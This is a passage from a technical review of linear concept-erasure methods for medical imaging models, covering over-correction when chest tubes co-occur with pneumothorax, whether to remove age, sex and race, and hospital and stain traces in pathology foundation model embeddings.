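Holstege and colleagues also tested whether removing a concept harms a model that does not rely on it. They trained a language model to recognize contradictions between two sentences, using only examples without "!!" at the end. Training therefore did not teach the model to rely on exclamation marks, and removing them as a concept should not have affected its accuracy. They then fitted the removal methods to other data, in which "!!" was correlated with contradiction. JSE did not reduce accuracy, while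 the other methods, including LEACE, reduced it more as the correlation grew.

JSE also did better than the other methods on photographs of birds and faces, but only about as well as LEACE in the main experiment on text. Holstege and colleagues did not test it on medical images. JSE assumes that the concept and task directions are perpendicular, an assumption that failed for P-ClArC in Bareeva and colleagues' skin models.

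### Over-correction when the artifact and the disease occur together

Linear erasure gives the images with and without a tube the same mean activations, so every linear head gives the two groups the same average score. But the group with a tube should score higher on average, because 88% of it has pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the other group. A head that still detects the disease can only equalize the averages by giving patients with a tube lower scores than other patients with the same diagnosis.

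Suppose that pneumothorax raises the score by 1 point, and that an image with neither pneumothorax nor a tube scores 0. The averages are equal only if a tube lowers the score by 0.77:

| | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

A treated pneumothorax now scores only 0.23 points above a normal X-ray, whereas an untreated one scores a full point above it.

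He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Their proposition concerns activations whose means are equal with and without the artifact, in data where the artifact and the disease are associated (β ≠ 0). It states that no linear score can then have both of these properties:

- Patients with the same diagnosis have the same average score whether or not they have the artifact.
- Patients with the disease have a different average score from patients without it.

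Suppose a score has the first property, and let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be its averages for patients with and without the disease. Its average is $g_0 + \pi_1(g_1 - g_0)$ for patients with a tube and $g_0 + \pi_0(g_1 - g_0)$ for those without one. The difference is $\beta(g_1 - g_0)$. Erasure makes this difference zero, and β is not zero, so $g_1 = g_0$. The score therefore lacks the second property and is useless for diagnosis, at least on average.

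The proposition applies to both fixed and retrained linear heads, and to any linear correction that equalizes the means. This includes P-ClArC with a pattern-CAV if the CAV comes from images in which the two groups have different disease rates.

The cost in AUROC can be estimated by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ in each of the four groups. Let Δ be the difference in average score between patients with and without the disease who have the same tube status, divided by σ. For two normal distributions whose means are Δσ apart, the chance that a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the AUROC within a group. Erasure reduces the gap between a treated pneumothorax and a normal X-ray from Δ to (1 − β)Δ, so the AUROC for that comparison becomes

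$$\text{AUC}_{10} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Before erasure, the AUROC for untreated pneumothoraces against X-rays with neither finding was 0.886, which gives Δ/√2 = 1.21. Multiplying by 1 − 0.77 gives 0.28, so the predicted AUROC for treated pneumothoraces is Φ(0.28), or about 0.61. Treated pneumothoraces should therefore become hard to distinguish from normal X-rays, even if the correction leaves every real feature intact. With β = 0.1 instead of 0.77, the predicted AUROC is 0.86, so over-correction matters mainly for artifacts strongly linked to the disease.

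Over-correcting for tubes lowers the scores of patients whom doctors have already treated. Doing the same for ink or rulers could be more dangerous. Dermatologists tend to mark and measure the moles that worry them, so over-correction would lower the scores of melanomas they already suspected.

### What happened to chest X-ray embeddings

After erasing information about tubes from the RAD-DINO embeddings described earlier, He and colleagues also trained new heads on the edited embeddings to detect pneumothorax. They compared LEACE with their own variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which erases tube information within each diagnosis. All values in the table are AUROCs on new patients.

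| | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Untreated pneumothorax against neither finding, linear head | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated pneumothorax against neither finding, linear head | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

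After LEACE, the linear head was much worse at detecting treated pneumothoraces than untreated ones, whereas before it was better at detecting treated ones. The measured 0.614 is very close to the predicted 0.61, but this is partly luck, because two effects pushed the result in opposite directions. LEACE also weakened the real signs of disease, which lowered the result, and the means it equalizes were only approximately equal on new patients, which raised it.

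Holstege and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in photographs of birds. After they applied LEACE and two other methods, their models did much worse on common combinations, such as land birds on land, than on rare ones. They suspected that the methods had mixed up bird and background features. The requirement of equal means could also explain this, because it penalizes the common combinations.

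The small neural network lost only 0.021, because equal means do not constrain a nonlinear head. However, He and colleagues found that the tube also remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital that trains a neural network on these embeddings could therefore recover most of the lost accuracy, but the network could also relearn the shortcut.

The study considered a privacy scenario in which a hospital shares embeddings for detecting pneumothorax but does not want recipients to learn which patients had a chest tube. Erasure therefore fails if recipients can still detect the tube. Shortcut correction instead requires that the diagnosis not depend on the tube, and an AUROC of 0.771 for detecting tubes does not show whether it does. The proposition and the loss of accuracy also apply to shortcut correction, because they do not depend on why someone erased the concept.

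The study's results also suggest caution about a common check, testing whether the corrected model's output still predicts the artifact. Even a perfect pneumothorax detector would predict tubes with an AUROC of 0.5 + β/2, or about 0.89, because most patients with a tube have the disease. Before erasure, the linear head's pneumothorax score predicted tubes with an AUROC of 0.909, slightly higher than the disease alone can explain. After LEACE, the AUROC fell to 0.569, which looks like a success but mostly reflects over-correction.

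### Erasing within each diagnosis

A correction for a shortcut should make patients with the same diagnosis get the same average score, with or without the artifact. It does not need to make the averages equal over all patients. TC-LEACE aims at the first of these. It measures how activations vary with tubes among patients with pneumothorax, and separately among patients without it. It then removes both directions:

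$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \Sigma^{1/2} P_C\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

This is the LEACE formula except for $P_C$, which keeps the part of the rescaled activations that lies along either direction. Neither direction includes the term β**m**, because each is computed from patients with the same diagnosis. Matching the diagnoses when fitting a CAV works for the same reason. Fitting TC-LEACE requires the diagnosis for each image, but applying it to a new image does not, because the edit is the same for every image.

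TC-LEACE reduced the linear head's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, while tubes were about as detectable within each diagnosis as after LEACE. Keeping the shortcut could explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because the AUROC also rose from 0.808 to 0.854 among patients without tubes. Treated pneumothoraces were still somewhat easier to detect than untreated ones (0.887 against 0.854). That gap may be residual bias, or treated pneumothoraces may be larger on average.

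Results were similar with two other pretrained models. TC-LEACE cut the linear head's loss by about three quarters in each. In the 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only when the attributes were strongly associated. Over all the pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For weakly associated pairs, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

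The medical evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels, and it depends on a rare group, patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues divided the patients into five parts and tested on each in turn, with only 34 images from this group in each part. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such images. Among patients without pneumothorax, a linear classifier still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.651 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.608 after LEACE. When the team included the test images in the fitting data, the AUROC fell to 0.502 after TC-LEACE and 0.564 after LEACE. TC-LEACE therefore did what the theory predicts on the data used to fit it, but it needs more examples of the rare group to work as well on new patients.

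### Why protecting the disease signal is not enough

An apparent way out is to require that erasure leave the disease signal alone. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed a method that does this, which He and colleagues call SPLINCE. It looks for the matrix **P** that changes the activations least while satisfying two conditions:

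$$\mathbf{P}\,\text{Cov}(\mathbf{a}, \text{tube}) = \mathbf{0}, \qquad \mathbf{P}\,\text{Cov}(\mathbf{a}, \text{disease}) = \text{Cov}(\mathbf{a}, \text{disease})$$

LEACE imposes only the condition on the left, which makes the mean activations equal with and without a tube. SPLINCE also imposes the condition on the right, which preserves the difference in mean activations between patients with and without the disease. By the proposition, a linear head that uses this difference must then give different average scores to patients with the same diagnosis, depending on whether they have a tube.

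SPLINCE also makes no difference if a developer retrains a linear head without penalizing large weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that any two projections that delete the same direction then give identical predictions. An invertible linear transformation converts one set of remaining activations into the other, and the retrained head's weights can compensate for that transformation. On the X-ray embeddings, retrained linear classifiers' results on new patients differed by at most 0.003 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

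The choice matters more for a fixed head. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested this on language models that completed sentences about people's professions. They wanted the models to ignore stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but still use facts, such as a waitress being a woman. In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19. This factor fell to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. Both methods reduced stereotyping by similar amounts. A fixed X-ray head might also keep more of its accuracy with SPLINCE than with LEACE, but it would still score treated patients too low.

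### How orthogonalization can add information about the artifact

Another method uses the artifact label of every image, including new ones. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, fit a linear regression that predicts the embeddings from known attributes and keep only what the regression leaves unexplained. For a single yes/no attribute this amounts to

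$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (t - p)\,\mathbf{d}$$

where *t* is 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if not, *p* is the share of images that have it, and **d** is the difference in means. The *LEACE* paper derives the same formula as the smallest edit that equalizes the means when the label of every image is known.

Weber and colleagues applied the method to age, sex and race in chest X-ray embeddings. In one set of embeddings, a linear model's AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, with little effect on diagnostic accuracy. But they tested only linear models, and none of these attributes is likely to be as closely tied to a disease as chest tubes are to pneumothorax.

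When He and colleagues used the method on tubes, a small neural network became better at detecting them. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical images and text.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that tubes have no effect on the activations, so **u** = 0 and a tube can't be detected from the activations once the diagnosis is known. The difference in means is still 0.77**m**, because patients with a tube are more often ill. Orthogonalization subtracts this vector from the activations of every image with a tube. Among patients with the same disease, the activations of those with and without a tube now differ by 0.77**m** on average, so the correction has added information about tubes to the embeddings.

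LEACE cannot add information in this way, because it calculates each edit from the activations alone. A hospital that knows which images contain an artifact should therefore be careful about using those labels to edit the embeddings. Subtracting the average difference within each diagnosis would avoid the term β**m**, but it would require knowing every new patient's diagnosis, which the model is supposed to predict.

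### How to tell the causes apart

A single accuracy figure mixes all three causes, but comparing certain groups of patients can separate them. The developer needs test images with labels for both the disease and the artifact, and calculates two AUROCs before and after the correction:

1. **Disease without the artifact, against neither.** No image in this comparison has the artifact, so neither lost credit nor a lower score for images with the artifact can affect it. A fall indicates damage to real features.
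2. **Disease with the artifact, against neither.** If the model relied on the shortcut, this AUROC starts out higher than the other one. A fall to the same level is consistent with lost credit. If it ends up clearly lower, the correction has probably overshot.

These comparisons let us roughly break down LEACE's effect on the X-ray embeddings. The AUROC for treated pneumothoraces fell by 0.335, from 0.949 to 0.614. Of that drop, 0.063 is lost credit, the original advantage over untreated pneumothoraces. Another 0.078 is damage, the amount by which the AUROC for untreated pneumothoraces fell. The remaining 0.194 is over-correction, the amount by which treated pneumothoraces ended up below untreated ones.

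If every patient with pneumothorax is paired with every patient without it, about 39% of the pairs compare a treated pneumothorax with an image that has neither finding, and 60% compare an untreated one with such an image. Weighted by these shares, lost credit accounts for about 0.02 of the linear head's total loss of 0.176, and damage and over-correction account for about 0.08 each. For TC-LEACE, lost credit accounts for about 0.01, damage for about 0.03, and over-correction for none.

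This breakdown assumes that treated and untreated pneumothoraces would be equally easy to detect if tubes had no influence. If an artifact is easy to paste into images, a developer can avoid this assumption by adding it to images with known diagnoses and measuring how the disease score changes. If the score rises, the corrected model still uses the artifact as evidence of disease. If it falls, the correction has gone too far, unless the pasted artifact is hiding part of the disease.

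The test for damage that Holstege and colleagues used on text would also work for medical images. A developer could train a separate head only on images without tubes, apply the tube correction to it, and test it on other images without tubes. Any loss of accuracy must come from the correction, because this head could not have learned the shortcut.

If the problem is lost credit, the developer can accept the lower score or retrain the head on more patients without the artifact. If the problem is damage, it may help to use a vector from better matched images or a reactive correction that leaves images without the artifact unchanged. If the problem is over-correction, the developer should fit the correction within each diagnosis, or use a sample in which the disease is equally common with and without the artifact, so that β is zero.

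Developers can also estimate the risk of over-correction before changing anything, because the formula needs only β and the AUROCs within each group. Across the 85 pairs of celebrity attributes, these estimates explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the linear heads' losses on pairs of people who differed in the erased attribute. For the X-rays, the estimated loss on such pairs was 0.146 and the measured loss was 0.128.

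## Should age, sex and race be removed in the same way?

A ruler doesn't change the mole beside it, so a model should give the same diagnosis with or without the ruler. Age, sex and race are different because they can be shortcuts, real risk factors or both. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, is far more common in older people, so age helps predict who has it. But in PAPILA, a public collection of retinal photographs, the healthy people are younger than the patients because of how researchers assembled the collection, and a model trained on it can learn a link with age that doesn't match any clinic's patients. Aging and glaucoma also both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so a model that uses only signs of glaucoma will still pick up some information about age.

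Testing a correction for age or sex is also harder, because researchers can't add either to an image the way they can paste in a timestamp. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) ask what a "male" version of a woman's chest X-ray should change. It could be the shape of the torso, the tissue, the size of the organs or the way disease appears, and each choice gives a different test.

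### The case for removal

Networks can predict a patient's race from X-rays even when doctors can't. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 for networks tested on patients of similar body-mass index, compared with 0.55 for predictions from body-mass index alone. A model that contains this information could use it to reproduce biases in its training labels, or could rely on correlations that don't hold for other patients.

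Diagnostic models also miss disease more often in some groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding". This rate was higher for patients who were female, young, Black or on low incomes.

There is direct evidence that models use age and sex as shortcuts. Sharma (*Shortcut or Overlap?*, 2026) erased both from the embeddings of six pretrained models and retrained linear classifiers for glaucoma, enlarged heart and fluid around the lung. The AUROC fell in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09 on PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset. Sharma then paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, and repeated the erasure within the pairs. PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well, so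 those were matched on age alone. After allowing for the loss from erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes, no loss within the pairs exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect that Sharma considered measurable. If age and glaucoma shared directions in the embedding, erasing age would still have lowered the AUROC.

Sharma concludes that every loss is best explained as a shortcut. However, matching removes any benefit from knowing a patient's age, including the benefit that comes from older people getting more glaucoma. The test shows that the models gained from the link between age and diagnosis, but not whether that link is real or an accident of data collection. The test can also miss a modest overlap. When Sharma planted one in the retinal embeddings, the measured effect was 0.004, below the threshold.

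### The case against removal

Petersen and colleagues argue that a medical model should often contain information about patient groups. A model that gives men and women the same distribution of breast cancer predictions is wrong, because the disease is much rarer in men. A correct model's predictions differ between the sexes, so its activations must differ too.

The cost of forcing them to be the same has a lower limit. Let π₀ and π₁ be the disease rates in two groups, and let *q* be the share of patients whom the model calls ill. If the activations have the same distribution in both groups, *q* must be the same as well. In each group, the error rate *e* is at least the difference between *q* and the true disease rate, so

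$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |q - \pi_0| + |q - \pi_1| \;\ge\; |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have an enlarged heart, a model that flags both groups at the same rate must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clear the images are. He and colleagues proved a closely related conflict for chest tubes.

As with tubes, an alternative is to make the activations match only among patients with the same diagnosis. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, making the groups match overall lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the gap in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.40. Matching within each outcome lowered the AUROC only to 0.86 and narrowed the gap to 0.08. In theory,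 it is also better for models that move between hospitals, because the match still holds when the disease becomes more or less common in each group, provided that the disease looks the same.

Matching within each diagnosis still has two drawbacks. First, the model's risk scores generally can't be accurate for every group. For example, if 30% of the patients with a score of 30% are ill in one group, the share will generally be different in another. Second, matching can hide how severe the disease is, because if one group's patients tend to have more advanced disease, the model has to represent a severe case in that group like a mild case in the other.

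*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves more generally that if the test patients resemble the training patients, any method that removes sensitive information ordinary training would have encoded will harm performance. But the proof doesn't cover patients who differ from those in the training set, and shortcut correction is mainly meant for them.

Petersen and colleagues also think encoding demographic information may help. A model that learns which physical differences matter may do better for people who fall between categories, such as mixed-race patients, than one that depends on the categories. They accept that removing the information can help when a new population has no diagnostic labels, and that a mild penalty on unnecessarily strong encoding may be useful.

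### Erasing all three from chest X-ray embeddings

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, used LEACE, the linear erasure method described earlier, to remove age, sex and race together from embeddings of 15,000 CheXpert patients' X-rays. They then trained small neural networks to diagnose disease from the edited embeddings, and compared each group's underdiagnosis rate with that of the largest group for the same attribute (for age, patients aged 60 to 80).

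| Underdiagnosis gap | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black patients, compared with White | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

A gap of 0.167 means that the model missed disease about 17 percentage points more often in patients under 40 than in the reference group. Erasure removed two thirds of this gap with BiomedCLIP and a quarter with RAD-DINO. Overall AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. The change in BiomedCLIP's race gap was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

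The age result probably arises because younger patients are less often ill, so a model that uses age gives them lower scores, and more of those who are ill fall below the alarm threshold. Erasing age weakens this effect but also discards true information about risk, which may be why the AUROC fell.

For patients over 80, BiomedCLIP's gap went from −0.027 to +0.035, meaning that the model missed disease in these patients less often than in the reference group before erasure and more often afterwards. A smaller gap may also hide harm, because the gap can shrink either when the model misses less disease in young patients or when it misses more in the reference group. A hospital would need each group's rate of missed disease to know which had happened.

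Much of the information also remained after erasure. A small neural network could still read sex from the edited RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before. For age, the AUROC after erasure was 0.692 with RAD-DINO and 0.561 with BiomedCLIP, which may help explain why the age gap narrowed less with RAD-DINO. Erasure didn't improve privacy. With RAD-DINO, an attack that guesses whether a patient was in the training set had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after.

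These results are preliminary. The main comparisons rest on three training runs, and Askari and Golnari fitted the eraser to all the patients, including the test patients. They did this to study the effect of erasure, not to build a usable correction, but LEACE's guarantee weakens on new patients, so a hospital might see less benefit. The starting gaps also depend on the dataset. In the NIH collection, the model missed disease 6 to 10 percentage points less often in patients aged 60 to 80 than in those aged 40 to 60. An eraser that helps in one collection may need to correct a different gap in another.

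### Using a concept vector to choose which layers to retrain

A CAV can also guide a correction without being the direction that the correction removes. Correa, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning*, trained a network with two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's race. Each training step has two passes. The first teaches the network both tasks by reducing

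$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda L_{\text{race}}$$

The second reduces $-\lambda L_{\text{race}}$, which changes the weights so that race becomes harder to predict.

Doing this to the whole network can make the diagnosis less accurate, so they retrained only some of the layers. The first version chose them by deleting filters and checking which deletions reduced the accuracy of race prediction most. The later version, *Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024), uses CAVs to find the layers that learn race and retrains only as far as those layers. *Adversarial Debiasing techniques towards 'fair' skin lesion classification* (Correa-Medero, Patel and Banerjee, 2023) used TCAV to choose the layer for reducing a model's use of skin color, and reports that the model then detected malignant lesions equally well on light and dark skin.

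The 2024 work covers chest X-rays and mammograms, with race as the only attribute. On chest X-rays from outside the training hospital, the corrected models had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the original models and 0.81 for models given ordinary fine-tuning. On mammograms from a mainly Hispanic population, their average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.86, although the correction had used data from only White, Black and Asian patients.

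These gains are large, but they don't show that race was the problem. An AUROC of 0.57 is close to guessing, so the original X-ray models may have failed for other reasons, such as differences in equipment. The averages also don't measure the gap between groups.

The 2021 results do measure it, as one group's sensitivity divided by that of White patients. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the ratio for Black patients fell from 1.33 to 1.11, while the AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.883. For classifying breast density on mammograms, the ratio for Asian patients fell from 3.37 to 1.67 in the low-density classes but hardly changed for one of the denser classes. Correa and colleagues suggest this is because most Asian women have denser breasts, so race is truly linked to the correct answer.

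### What a model encodes and what its diagnosis uses

A model can encode an attribute without any benefit to the diagnosis, but arguments for removing an attribute often start from the fact that the model encodes it. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, breast density models fine-tuned to predict race reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not the original density model had seen patients of different races in training.

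In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Yeonsu Kim, Yangwon Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding and use separately on 230,697 X-rays from a hospital in Boston. To measure encoding, they tested how well a linear model could predict each of 24 patient attributes from an embedding. To measure use, they subtracted the attribute by linear regression, much as Weber and colleagues did, then retrained the classifiers for ten X-ray findings and recorded how far the AUROC fell. The table gives averages over six pretrained models.

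| Attribute | Encoding (AUROC) | Use (fall in AUROC) | Association with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 | 0.24 |
| Age | not comparable | 0.012 | 0.23 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.35 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 0.38 |

The last column is the average absolute log odds ratio, which is 0 if a finding is equally common with and without the attribute. Across all combinations of attribute, finding and model, this association explained about half of the variation in use. Adding the strength of encoding explained less than one percentage point more. Sex was the easiest attribute to read and almost the least useful, because the findings were about equally common in men and women.

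Removing race barely narrowed the average AUROC gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079. Removing age along with those two conditions lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 without narrowing the gaps between sexes or age groups. Some of the racial gap is probably noise, since the highest of four uncertain values will exceed the lowest even if the model performs equally well on all four groups. Averaged over the findings, the groups' AUROCs were nearly the same, at 0.752 to 0.767.

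This result can be consistent with that of Askari and Golnari, who narrowed the age gap by erasing age, because they measured missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold rather than AUROC. As with the inked moles, shifting all of a group's scores up or down together changes missed diagnoses much more than AUROC. Removing age can therefore reduce missed diagnoses in young patients without changing any group's AUROC.

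Both measurements of use are linear. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more complex head could use information that a linear one doesn't. The data also come from one hospital, with many emergency and intensive-care patients, so the associations may differ elsewhere.

### Deciding whether to remove an attribute

A good way to decide whether to remove an attribute is to start by comparing each group's rates of missed disease and false alarms at the threshold the hospital will use, because a model encoding an attribute is not a good reason to remove it. If the rates differ between groups, the next step is to remove one attribute at a time and see whether they change. Yeonsu Kim and colleagues recommend starting with the attributes most strongly associated with the finding among the hospital's own patients.

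If removal does change the errors, the decision depends on where the association comes from. When it comes from how the data were assembled, as in PAPILA, it is a shortcut, and the developer can balance the training data or erase the attribute within each diagnosis. When the disease really is more common in one group, removal discards useful information, and less harmful options are worth trying first. Petersen and colleagues favor balanced training, collecting more data from groups on which the model performs poorly, and checking whether their diagnostic labels are biased. A lower alarm threshold for patients under 40 would also catch more disease in that group without changing the embedding, but it would cause more false alarms there.

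## Can hospital, stain and scanner traces be removed from pathology models?

Unlike age, the shade of a stain is never a risk factor for cancer, so a model can ignore it without losing medically useful information. But stains, scanners and patients all differ between hospitals, so trying to remove a hospital's traces can also remove signs of disease.

### How a slide carries its origin

To make a slide, a laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, cuts it into thin sections and stains it. The usual stains are hematoxylin, which colors cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colors most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces an image that can contain billions of pixels. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of non-biological variation that affect models.

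Software divides the slide image into small patches, and a large pretrained (foundation) model turns each patch into an embedding. A smaller model then combines the embeddings into a diagnosis for the slide. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones, the smaller model can learn to distinguish between the hospitals instead of between malignant and benign tissue.

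In 2018, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller introduced regression concept vectors to explain a classifier of breast tissue. They used regression because many tissue properties, such as the size of the nuclei, vary by degree. A linear regression predicts the measured property from the classifier's activations, and its weights give the concept's direction. The same approach would suit stain intensity, which also varies by degree. The pattern-CAV formula also works for such measurements and is less likely than the regression weights to give the wrong direction.

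### How strongly models encode the hospital

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches from five types of cancer at five medical centers and trained logistic regressions on the embeddings. With ten foundation models, these predicted the center with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. An eleventh, much smaller model gave 69% for the center, but only 49% for the cancer type.

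Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested classifiers on patients who were not in the training data, so the classifiers could not identify a patch's source by recognizing individual patients. For most of their nine models, a linear classifier still identified which of five sources a lung cancer patch came from with over 90% accuracy. It was nearly perfect at distinguishing the two Dutch hospitals in CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph node slides from women with breast cancer.

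The two teams later collaborated on PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, the source hospital could be identified from the embeddings of the 20 models tested with 88% to 98% accuracy.

### Two robustness indices with the same name

As with age and sex, a model can encode the hospital without the diagnosis depending on it. Both teams therefore also measured whether the embeddings group more by tissue type or by hospital. For each patch, they found the *k* patches with the most similar embeddings. They then counted, over all patches, the neighbors that shared both tissue type and hospital (SS), only tissue type (SO) or only hospital (OS).

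Both studies call their measure the robustness index, but the formulas differ. de Jong and colleagues divide all neighbors of the same type by all neighbors from the same hospital, with *k* = 50:

$$R = \frac{\text{SS} + \text{SO}}{\text{SS} + \text{OS}}$$

PathoROB leaves out the neighbors that share both, as Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain:

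$$\text{RI} = \frac{\text{SO}}{\text{SO} + \text{OS}}$$

The first index has no upper limit, and a value of 1 means that tissue type and hospital are balanced. The second runs from 0 to 1, with the balance at 0.5. If SS is 30, SO is 12 and OS is 4, the first index is 42/34, or 1.24, and the second is 12/16, or 0.75. A value of 0.84 would mean that the hospital dominates if it came from the first index, but that tissue type dominates if it came from the second.

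On the first scale, the ten foundation models scored between 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only one above 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the PathoROB scale. BIFOLD found that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, as did models trained on both images and text.

PathoROB's index has a weakness. A patch counts only if at least one of its neighbors is of the SO or OS kind, and on the benchmark's lymph node images only 10% to 46% of patches qualified, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues propose a score that covers every patch. They take the average distance to the five nearest SO patches, $d_{SO}$, and to the five nearest OS patches, $d_{OS}$, and compute

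$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

A negative score means that a patch is closer to different tissue from the same hospital than to the same tissue from another hospital. Even with Virchow2, 13% of the lymph node patches scored zero or below, and with the worst model, Hibou-L, 99% did.

PathoROB's index is still useful for identifying models prone to shortcuts. Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data in which the hospital increasingly predicted the diagnosis. Models with a higher index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets. On hospitals that were not in the training data, the correlations were weaker for their own score, at 0.64 to 0.85.

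### From trace to shortcut

Kömen and colleagues show how much harm the hospital's trace can do. They trained linear classifiers to detect tumors in patches from the two CAMELYON16 hospitals. When both hospitals supplied equal numbers of tumor and normal patches, accuracy was above 90%. In the most extreme version, all the training tumor patches came from one hospital and all the normal ones from the other, and the test set reversed this. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 50%, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. A classifier that relied only on the hospital would have scored 0%, so these classifiers were still using some information about the tissue.

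A perfect link between hospital and tumor label is unusual, but accuracy dropped significantly even when 83% of one hospital's training patches were tumor, compared with 17% of the other's. Two hospitals with very different patients could plausibly differ that much.

### Normalizing the stain

The traditional remedy, stain normalization, adjusts the image before it reaches the model. Two common methods are Reinhard's, which matches the average and spread of an image's colors to those of a reference, and Macenko's, which estimates the two stains separately and rescales each.

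Stain normalization doesn't remove enough of these traces. In Kömen and colleagues' study, linear classifiers could still identify the source of normalized images from most models, with over 80% accuracy for the lung patches and over 97% for the lymph nodes. Normalization improved tumor detection when hospital and diagnosis were linked in the training data, but detection was still worse than chance when the link was most extreme. Normalization matches overall color, but scanners also differ in sharpness and compression, and laboratories differ in how thickly they cut the tissue.

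Another option is to train a model to ignore the stain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction*, make two copies of each patch, multiply the strength of each stain by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, and train a small network to give both copies the same embedding. The training uses images from only one source. They then trained classifiers on that source and tested them on others:

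| Test on another source | No normalization | Macenko | Stain-invariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tissue grading, accuracy | 10.8% | 25.4% | 45.7% |
| Detecting dividing cells, average F1 score on two other scanners | 0.369 | 0.482 | 0.626 |

The network clearly beat Macenko's method, but it still graded fewer than half of the prostate patches correctly. The prostate sources differed in more than stain, since one contained tissue from needle biopsies and the other contained tissue from surgically removed prostates.

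### Correcting finished embeddings

A hospital that already has embeddings can correct those directly. The simplest method subtracts each hospital's mean. If **μ**_c is the mean embedding of hospital *c* and **μ** is the overall mean, then

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\boldsymbol{\mu}_c - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

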